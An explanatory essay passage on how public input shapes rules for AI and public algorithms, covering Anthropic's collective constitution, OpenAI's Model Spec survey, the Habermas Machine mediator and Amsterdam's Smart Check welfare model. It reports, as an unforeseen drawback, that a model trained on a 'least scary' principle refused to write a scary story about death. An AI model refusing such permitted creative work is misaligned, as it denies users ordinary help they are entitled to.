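The hundred can stop A, but they can't get C adopted, even though 95 of them want it. They would have to persuade most of the other nine hundred, and on Polis they can argue for C only through the wording of the statement.

The power to block a statement is most useful to people who are content with the default that applies without it. In this experiment, Anthropic largely decided what that default was. Its staff chose the pre-training data, the human feedback on helpfulness and the prompts used in training, and these stayed the same whichever constitution they used. If Anthropic's default suits the nine hundred, they lose little when a statement is blocked, but the hundred cannot change a default that harms them on their own.

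Two of the statements that split the real groups were that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers had written both as starting statements, and neither entered the constitution. But the public constitution does tell the model to encourage "the common good between humans" and to respect "human autonomy". Both ideas had enough support in each group to be included, and the groups disagreed only about which should come first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

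Minorities do sometimes get a rule they need. The public constitution includes a principle favoring answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically address. The principle needed broad support from people without disabilities to pass, and such goodwill is easier to obtain for a rule that places almost no burden on them.

### What the public's rules changed

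The organisers trained two versions of a small Claude model, one on each constitution, and kept everything else identical. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. That is encouraging, but a benchmark can't establish that disabled people would find the chatbot better to use. Human raters noticed little difference between the models, though they slightly preferred the one with Anthropic's constitution when judging harmlessness.

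Huang and colleagues also gave the models opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model's answers were slightly less similar to every political group's, by two to three points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Taking rules from a representative sample therefore did not produce a chatbot with representative opinions. The participants may not have wanted one, since they asked for balance and impartiality.

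Rules that nearly everyone approves can still have drawbacks that few people foresee. One principle was "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model told one. People who supported the principle may have been thinking of threats rather than readers who enjoy horror. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, so they can see how an abstract rule works in practice. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

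### People without a vote or a group

The organisers accepted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The organisers assumed the filter would not bias the sample too much, citing a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about 42% had not, and the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT. Someone who never reads about AI may still deal with a company or school that uses a chatbot.

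Only people in the United States voted on the public principles. Anthropic's constitution had four principles against answers that would seem harmful or offensive to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The organisers also asked participants to vote on a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but it is not reflected in any of the 75 public principles. The people with the strongest reason to support it did not take part. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample cannot represent everyone whom language models affect.

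A minority that makes up 1% of the country's adults would have had about ten people in the sample. Anthropic had considered recruiting through organisations such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but settled on a representative sample as a manageable first step. The organisers could not balance the sample by race with the recruiter's tools. They also decided not to compare the votes of demographic groups, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. Those are respectable reasons, but without that comparison, readers cannot tell from the analysis whether any particular minority objected to a rule that passed.

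Even a minority with enough members can block a rule only if the software recognises it as a group. Suppose a rule would harm 50 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, and everyone else supports it. If all 50 belong to the group of 100, the score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, and the rule fails. If they are spread evenly, with 45 in the large group and five in the small one, the score is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and the rule passes easily, although the harm is the same. People who share a disability or an illness may disagree about everything else, and would then be spread across the groups in this way.

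*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), which examined 119 Polis consultations, notes that Polis also limits the number of groups, reporting between two and five however many kinds of opinion there are. The study also found that nobody can reproduce the exported groups from the votes alone, partly because each round of clustering starts from the previous one. Anthropic's case is better documented than most, since the organisers published their data and calculations. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) presents a method that does not depend on clusters, because its guarantees apply to every subset of voters, including those no algorithm has grouped together.

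### Reserving some rules for a minority

Bachmann and colleagues object that Anthropic's process "provides no formal guarantees" and ignores established results in social choice theory. They propose treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which voters elect a committee instead of a single person. The candidates are values, and the winning committee is the constitution. Some voting rules for such elections give each group seats in proportion to its size.

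Suppose a constitution has room for ten rules, and 1,000 people vote on eleven statements. A group of 900 approves ten statements and rejects the eleventh, while the other 100 people do the reverse. Choosing the statements with the most approvals gives the larger group all ten places. Group-aware consensus scores all eleven statements at zero, so it gives no reason to choose any of them. A proportional rule gives the larger group nine places and the smaller group one, so the smaller group can get a rule adopted as well as block one.

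Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) explain one such guarantee, called justified representation, in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. If n people choose k statements, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement, at least one member must approve something on the final list. In the example, n/k is 100, so the list must include a statement that at least one of the hundred approves.

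This guarantee would probably have changed nothing in 2023. With 1,002 people and 75 principles, n/k is about 13.4, so the guarantee covers any 14 people who agree on a statement. But it only requires that one of the 14 approve at least one of the 75 principles, and hardly anyone would reject every principle about honesty, kindness and avoiding harm. The guarantee could therefore be met while a minority got none of the rules that matter most to it.

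Stronger versions require each selected statement to represent about the same number of people. Hafid and colleagues tested several methods on data from Remesh, a platform similar to Polis. No method was best on every measure, but one that combined balanced representation with variety best balanced the two, particularly for lists of one to five statements. In a randomised trial that Gelauff cites, participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

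Those studies concern summaries of opinion, which can include contradictory views, but a chatbot can't put both liberty and the common good first in the same answer. A proportional constitution might have contained both statements that split Anthropic's participants, but someone would still have had to decide when each applied. Huang and colleagues mention that training could give principles different weights. If training used each principle in proportion to its support, the result would resemble a lottery between the two groups.

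Proportionality would also let any large enough group enact a prejudiced or false rule. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) rejects aggregated preferences as a target for this sort of reason. It argues that every AI system should meet fixed standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that values should vary only within those limits. The participants in 2023 chose much the same standards, and their constitution asks for truthful, law-abiding answers. A fixed limit, like Germany's ban on choosing crash victims by age, protects people whatever voters prefer, but it gives a minority no extra say over the rules.

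### OpenAI's survey and the people who decided

*Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compared its own rulebook, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. The sample was more international than Anthropic's, but it included few people from most of the countries.

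OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings, but did not write or vote on rules. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

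An average agreement rate of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with the Spec on one prompt in five, or that the same fifth of people always disagree with it. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It also warns that the model's reading of the Spec is only one interpretation, probably influenced by earlier training on human preferences.

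Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. One adopted change reworded the guidance on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected a proposal on tailored political content because of the risk of individualised targeting. OpenAI also postponed a change on erotica that participants had supported.

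The refusal on political content is defensible. Participants judged single answers, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if someone sent millions of tailored messages. OpenAI could consider the people who would receive them. But the same reviewers could have refused a proposal for commercial reasons, and participants had no vote to overrule them. In Anthropic's experiment, a published formula selected the rules, although the organisers controlled much of what came before and after it. OpenAI's participants had less control over the rules, but their answers fed into the rulebook for the company's commercial models.

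### Public input in 2026

In 2026 neither company appears to have consulted the public on its rules as Anthropic did in 2023. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's current rulebook, *Claude's constitution*, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, with contributions from many people inside and outside Anthropic and from several Claude models. Outside contributors can bring in views that the staff lack, but the company decides whom to ask.

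Before its August 2025 survey, OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, as it reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it revises the Spec in response to experience and feedback, and that it is investing in public feedback mechanisms, including collective alignment. This commits OpenAI to keep seeking public feedback but leaves it free to decide how to use that feedback.

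Anthropic (2026) also published a much larger survey, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025. It covered people's hopes and fears, their jobs, and how they wanted society to govern AI. Seventy-one per cent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts to do so.

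A minority making up 1% of the population would have had about 520 people in a sample of that size, compared with about ten in the 2023 experiment. That would be enough to learn whether most of its members objected to a particular rule for Claude, but the survey did not ask participants to vote on rules.

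## An AI mediator that drafts statements for a divided group

The people who voted on Anthropic's public constitution never answered one another's arguments. Critics of preference aggregation often say that people should deliberate before voting, by exchanging reasons and being open to changing their minds. A minority that would otherwise lose might persuade some of its opponents, or both sides might find an option that neither had considered.

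### Agreed norms instead of pooled preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that AI should maximise people's combined preferences. The usual theoretical argument for that idea is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, can represent each person's preferences, and that the AI's choices have the same structure. If the AI also prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

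U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the theorem's assumptions. Many people cannot put even their own values on a single scale, so there may be no numbers to add up. Comparing one person's numbers with another's also takes a moral judgement that the theorem does not supply. Developers may also collect answers to the wrong question. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but that would not make the chatbot fair to the writers. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto in such a case.

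They propose instead that each kind of AI system follow standards that its stakeholders negotiate. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming other people. They call this approach contractualist, after the philosophical tradition that bases moral rules on agreement. People would not have to agree on how to rank every outcome, and groups that disagreed could use different systems wherever one group's choice hardly affected the others. The main attraction for a minority is that an agreement, unlike a majority vote, requires its consent.

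However, requiring consent does less to protect people who would be badly off if they refused. Suppose a delivery company and its couriers are negotiating over scheduling software that would be worth 100 to them together. If the talks fail, the company still gets 60 and the couriers get 10. An agreement therefore adds 30, and if they split that equally, the company ends up with 75 and the couriers with 25. Both sides gain, but the gap between them remains 50. If both would have got nothing without an agreement, an equal split would have given them 50 each.

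Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate this, and say that a fair agreement may have to benefit everyone relative to an "originally fair bargaining position", or rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. These conditions would protect the couriers, but somebody has to decide whether a real negotiation meets them. Kazeev and Phan also warn that parties with bad values may agree on bad norms, and the procedure then endorses those values. Where no agreement is possible, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, which again relies on consent that nobody gave.

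### The Habermas Machine

Among the tools that might help people negotiate norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a system that researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe this "Habermas Machine" as a mediator that deals with each person in private. A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in these steps:

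1. Each member takes five minutes to write a paragraph giving an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats this process to produce several statements.
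5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank these too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to one another. The second model is a reward model like those used in RLHF, but it makes a separate prediction for each person, so the predictions still reflect the members' disagreements when the vote takes place.

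The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other by majority wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest victory. It also prevents near copies of a statement from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model writes all the candidates.

### Three against two

Suppose a group of five votes on three statements. Statement X supports lowering the voting age, Y supports a trial in local elections, and Z opposes lowering it. Three members rank them X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Z, Y, X.

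| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| X against Y | X wins, 3 to 2 |
| X against Z | X wins, 3 to 2 |
| Y against Z | Y wins, 3 to 2 |

X beats both other statements, so the Schulze method picks the majority's favourite. Y loses although it is everyone's second choice. A Borda count would also pick X, with 6 points to Y's 5 and Z's 4. A version of maximin based on the lowest rank anyone gives each statement would pick Y, because nobody ranks it last.

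Any protection for the two must therefore come from the drafting. If the language model never writes X, Y beats Z and wins. The critiques could also lead the system to revise Y so that one of the three comes to prefer it to X, in which case the new version beats X by 3 to 2. This requires a draft that appeals to just one member of the majority, but the two cannot submit one themselves.

The original system was not guaranteed to write such a draft. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it had no special mechanism for producing diverse candidates and only avoided exact duplicates. They add that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minorities. A 2022 predecessor scored statements by how strongly each person was likely to agree, and one version counted only the most dissenting member's score. The team now considers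 such scores questionable because they compare the strength of different people's feelings and may reward exaggeration.

The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg warned in a letter to *Science*, which had published the 2024 study, that different voting procedures can produce very different choices from the same inputs, as quoted by mattdpearce in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*. In the five-person group, for example, the voting procedure decides whether the compromise wins. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, Cohen and Kugelberg also suggest that people may trust the mediator because they misunderstand how much depends on such design choices.

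### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator and was offered a bonus for writing statements the group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

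The human mediators were amateurs, however, and the comparison left out the critique stage, so it tested only the first draft. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. So the machine's advantage over people doesn't seem to come from treating minorities better.

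The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured the revision only because they had put more work into it, so in another experiment 245 people ranked revised statements that either used their critiques or ignored them. They ranked the ones that used the critiques higher.

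Tessler and colleagues also asked whether groups ended up less divided. They measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. Across the three sets of groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who read one another's opinions without a mediator.

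But agreement rises whether minority members are persuaded by a good argument or simply give in. Opinions moved in both directions, but more often towards the initial majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Two findings count against the idea that people merely gave in. Participants who saw more statements leaning towards the majority were no more likely to move towards it, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. In a third of rounds, people still thought their own original paragraph expressed their view better than the group's final statement did.

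The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Agreement rose again. Support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker went from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Prisoners presumably took no part in these sessions, so if a government acted on the prison result, prisoners would be better off but would have had no say in the decision.

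### How the researchers weighed the minority's view

Tessler and colleagues conclude that the AI mediator avoids the "tyranny of the majority". Their evidence comes from a program that turns text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, the researchers drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then looked for the weighted average of the members' positions that best matched the position of the group's statement. They used the minority's share of the weights to measure its influence.

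The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If everyone in the majority is at +1 on the line and everyone in the minority is at −1, the first statement is at 0.71 − 0.29 = +0.42 and the revised one is at 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28. The critiques move the statement towards the minority, but it stays on the majority's side.

This is good evidence that the critique stage helps, but it is harder to say how much, because the measure records only where a statement falls on a line between yes and no. A statement that accepted the minority's main condition and one that vaguely acknowledged "concerns on both sides" could land at the same point. The measure is also rough, since the positions of people's paragraphs on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed.

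The figures are averages over many questions, so they do not show whether the same person was on the losing side of all three questions in a session. The minorities in these groups were also not necessarily minorities in the country. If 10% of the public holds a view, its supporters will be a majority in fewer than one in a hundred randomly chosen groups of five. Most groups will include no supporter, as with panels of five annotators.

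### When the prediction is wrong

Members vote only on the statements that survive the predicted vote. Suppose one of the three people in the majority would prefer the local trial, Y, to X, but the model predicts from her paragraph that she would prefer X. Y would beat X by 3 to 2 in a real vote, but X wins the predicted one. Unless another run produces Y, nobody learns that a compromise with majority support was available.

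Errors in predicting people's preferences may affect some groups more than others. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and that the system may favour people who express themselves well. People over 65 were under-represented in its training data. The researchers propose letting participants see and correct the system's predictions, and having it ask questions when it is unsure. Corrections would also give a minority a little more say, because its members could fix a wrong prediction before the system discarded a draft they would have liked.

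### Agreement without a right to refuse

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that the machine leaves out most of what makes deliberation worthwhile. Participants write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. A language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers then removed any questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández admits that a group could easily choose its own questions. The lack of contact is harder to fix. Private mediation can protect a shy or unpopular participant, but Tessler and colleagues concede that it loses much of the trust and empathy that meeting in person can build.

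He also argues that the designers misread Habermas, who held that people must be open to agreement to argue honestly but need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from another critic, Volpe. Palomo Hernández is less convincing when he calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian. He bases this on the 2022 predecessor, which picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but the later system counts rankings.

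His most serious charge is that the process cannot end with a finding that the two sides are irreconcilable. Every round produces a winning statement, and three members out of five can be enough to choose it. The other two can criticise the statement but cannot reject it. This departs far from the contractualist ideal, in which a norm needs the agreement of everyone it binds. Under the group-aware consensus used for Anthropic's public constitution, a small group could at least block a rule.

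Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. In a later paper, they suggest statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". These would help a minority by putting the disagreement on record. But the system selects for predicted approval, and people may approve most readily of wording that each side can read in its own way. "Young people deserve a greater say in politics" might please both sides of the voting-age question without settling it. The researchers also warn that maximising endorsement in large groups could lead to short, bland statements. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction.

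Vague wording did little harm in the experiments because the statements were not binding. No one's vote, taxes or immigration status depended on the result, so participants had little reason to misrepresent their views. With real stakes, they might exaggerate, as people can when a system averages their answers. The 2026 paper lists this among the unsolved problems, along with whether people would take part in good faith. It describes the machine's statements as proposals for people to approve or reject. If they decide by majority vote, the other three members of the group of five can still outvote the two, although the proposal may be better.

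### From five people to thousands

Much of the machine's appeal is that it can combine a thousand paragraphs in a few seconds, which no human mediator could do. Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements.

Under this plan, a minority's influence could depend on where its members sit. If 100 residents share an unusual concern and are spread evenly, each table has one of them. If a table's statement omits the concern, that table passes nothing about it to later stages, which combine the statements and not the original opinions. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, ten statements would focus on their concern. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, which the researchers count as an advantage,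 but anyone who finds a concern missing also needs a way to restore it.

Tests of ordinary AI summaries suggest that such losses happen. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions. A scoring model rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person. For people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, the scores were up to 0.08 lower on tariff policy and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes life. Dividing people at random produced a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the difference. But the gap was small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with human ones. The summarisers also had no predicted vote or critique stage, so the study does not show how the Habermas Machine would perform.

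Governments already use related tools. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) describes Engaged California, a state programme that first dealt with rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. He considers this a real gain because a city government could not otherwise have read so much. But he warns that summaries understate disagreement. If 200 out of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a tool may file them under "community impact" or drop them. Weinberg wants participants to be able to see how a tool classified their comments and report mistakes. He would also bar any tool that loses dissenting views more often than human summarisers do.

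*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because many people lack the time to read, write and return to a discussion. This could bring in carers or shift workers. But the AI would also take over the step that helped minorities most in the 2024 experiments, explaining what was wrong with a draft statement. A representative would have to predict each person's objections, which may be hardest when that person's views are unusual.

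## Welfare recipients and the algorithms that screened them in the Netherlands

When a government uses software to decide which benefit claimants to investigate, claimants rarely have much say. The stakes are also much higher than they were for the Habermas Machine's groups, because nothing depended on the statements those groups approved. Two Dutch systems selected claimants for investigation. Amsterdam built Smart Check despite opposition from its own advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates. The national government ran SyRI (System Risk Indication) under an act of parliament until a court struck it down in 2020.

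Welfare claimants had reason to be wary of screening algorithms. Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, of cheating the childcare benefits system. An algorithm that built risk profiles contributed to the scandal, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to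 125 residents out of debt collection.

Amsterdam gave its Smart Check model to three news organisations, MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains their account. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score.

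The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices. The city planned to test for this, but first it had to define bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four definitions, using results from the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
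| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had done nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the second, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the third measure, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

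A model can satisfy one definition of fairness and violate another. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and 10 applications in the first group and 20 in the second have real problems. A model finds 80% of the problems in each group and wrongly flags 8 people in each. The model is fair by the city's measure. But 8 of its 16 flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 8 of 24 in the second, so a flag is weaker evidence against someone in the first group.

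Reducing bias by one definition can increase it by another. Lighthouse Reports argues that it always does, but a model that made no mistakes would wrongly flag nobody in either group. Real models make mistakes, so someone has to choose a definition, and different groups may benefit from different ones. Officials in Amsterdam made that choice. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, later said that questions such as "What is bias?" were political and that the city had yet to settle them as a matter of policy.

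### What the recipients' council could do

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the ordinance that governed the council, allowed it up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for recipients speaking for themselves, and the rest were for organisations that represented them.

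The council could advise the city's executive on welfare policy with or without being asked. The executive had to explicitly consider the advice but did not have to follow it. The council had four weeks to answer a request for advice and could extend this once by another four weeks. Advice that arrived later did not count.

City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and returned for two more meetings. Members' criticism led the designers to drop variables, including some that could introduce bias, such as age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment despite this objection, so members influenced how the model worked but not whether the city would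 use it.

The 3% figure matters because even a fairly accurate model will mostly flag honest people if fraud is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, and a model catches 24 of them but also flags 8% of the other 970, or about 78 honest people. Roughly three-quarters of its flags are then wrong. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to caseworkers too. Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, so the figure is not enough to conclude that the model would have been worse than the screening it was meant to replace.

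Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project. He thought there was too much emotion in the group and that members feared another scandal. Henk Kroon, an advocate who helps recipients, worried that officials could hide behind "digital walls", which would make their mistakes harder to correct.

The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, published on openresearch.amsterdam, describe the council's input on Smart Check as valuable but do not mention that the council asked the city to stop the project. They also tell officials to make clear from the start how much influence citizens will have. By that standard, if stopping the project was never an option, the city should have told the council so in 2021.

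No elected body voted for Smart Check either. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it, and IJmker felt that she was "being informed" rather than asked to decide. Officials therefore overruled the recipients, rather than a majority of residents or their representatives outvoting them.

An advisory body also depends on the government it advises. On 24 January 2024, Amsterdam's elected council abolished the Participation Council at the executive's proposal. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) gives as the reason an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and the evaluation may have been right. For the next year, the city consulted recipients' organisations without an ordinance defining their role.

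A successor followed in January 2025 under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). It has 6 to 12 members and more administrative support. As before, the executive must consider the council's advice but doesn't have to follow it. The executive appoints the members, and it recruited the first group itself. Former members of the old council cannot join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who questioned officials about Smart Check as a council member.

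### What the tests and the pilot found

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and people with a Western nationality.

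| Screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants in the data deserved investigation, compared with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups appear to contain 50 such cases. The designers gave the remaining Western cases less weight and the remaining non-Western cases more. This makes the model less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

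The correction nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the designers did not try to correct others. The model already flagged blameless full-time parents more often than other blameless applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that their disadvantage was greater after the correction. The city had not tested for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model that treats migrants fairly on average may still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

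In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Raising the threshold could have fixed this.

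It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. The gap between women and men could be partly due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied, for example, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 22% more women, it would wrongly flag about 98 women, and a difference of 18 could easily arise by chance. But the city had set out to show that its system was fair, and de Koning acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate.

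In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the executive member responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Some staff had wanted another year to improve the model.

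The decision gave the Participation Council the outcome it had asked for twenty months earlier, but it resulted from test results and the prospect of political criticism rather than the council's advice. It also returned applicants to caseworkers who, according to the city's analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back to this process was also a decision. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

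Giving the recipients' council a veto over Smart Check would have left the existing biased screening in place. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients, and a veto would not have put any of these on the agenda.

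### The case against SyRI

SyRI had a stronger democratic basis than Smart Check. Parliament had authorised it by amending the law on the agencies that administer work and income support, as ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* explains. Social affairs ministry officials devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to list people suspected of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). It applied risk models to personal information in many public databases and produced alerts about individuals. The authorities used it in what they considered problem neighbourhoods.

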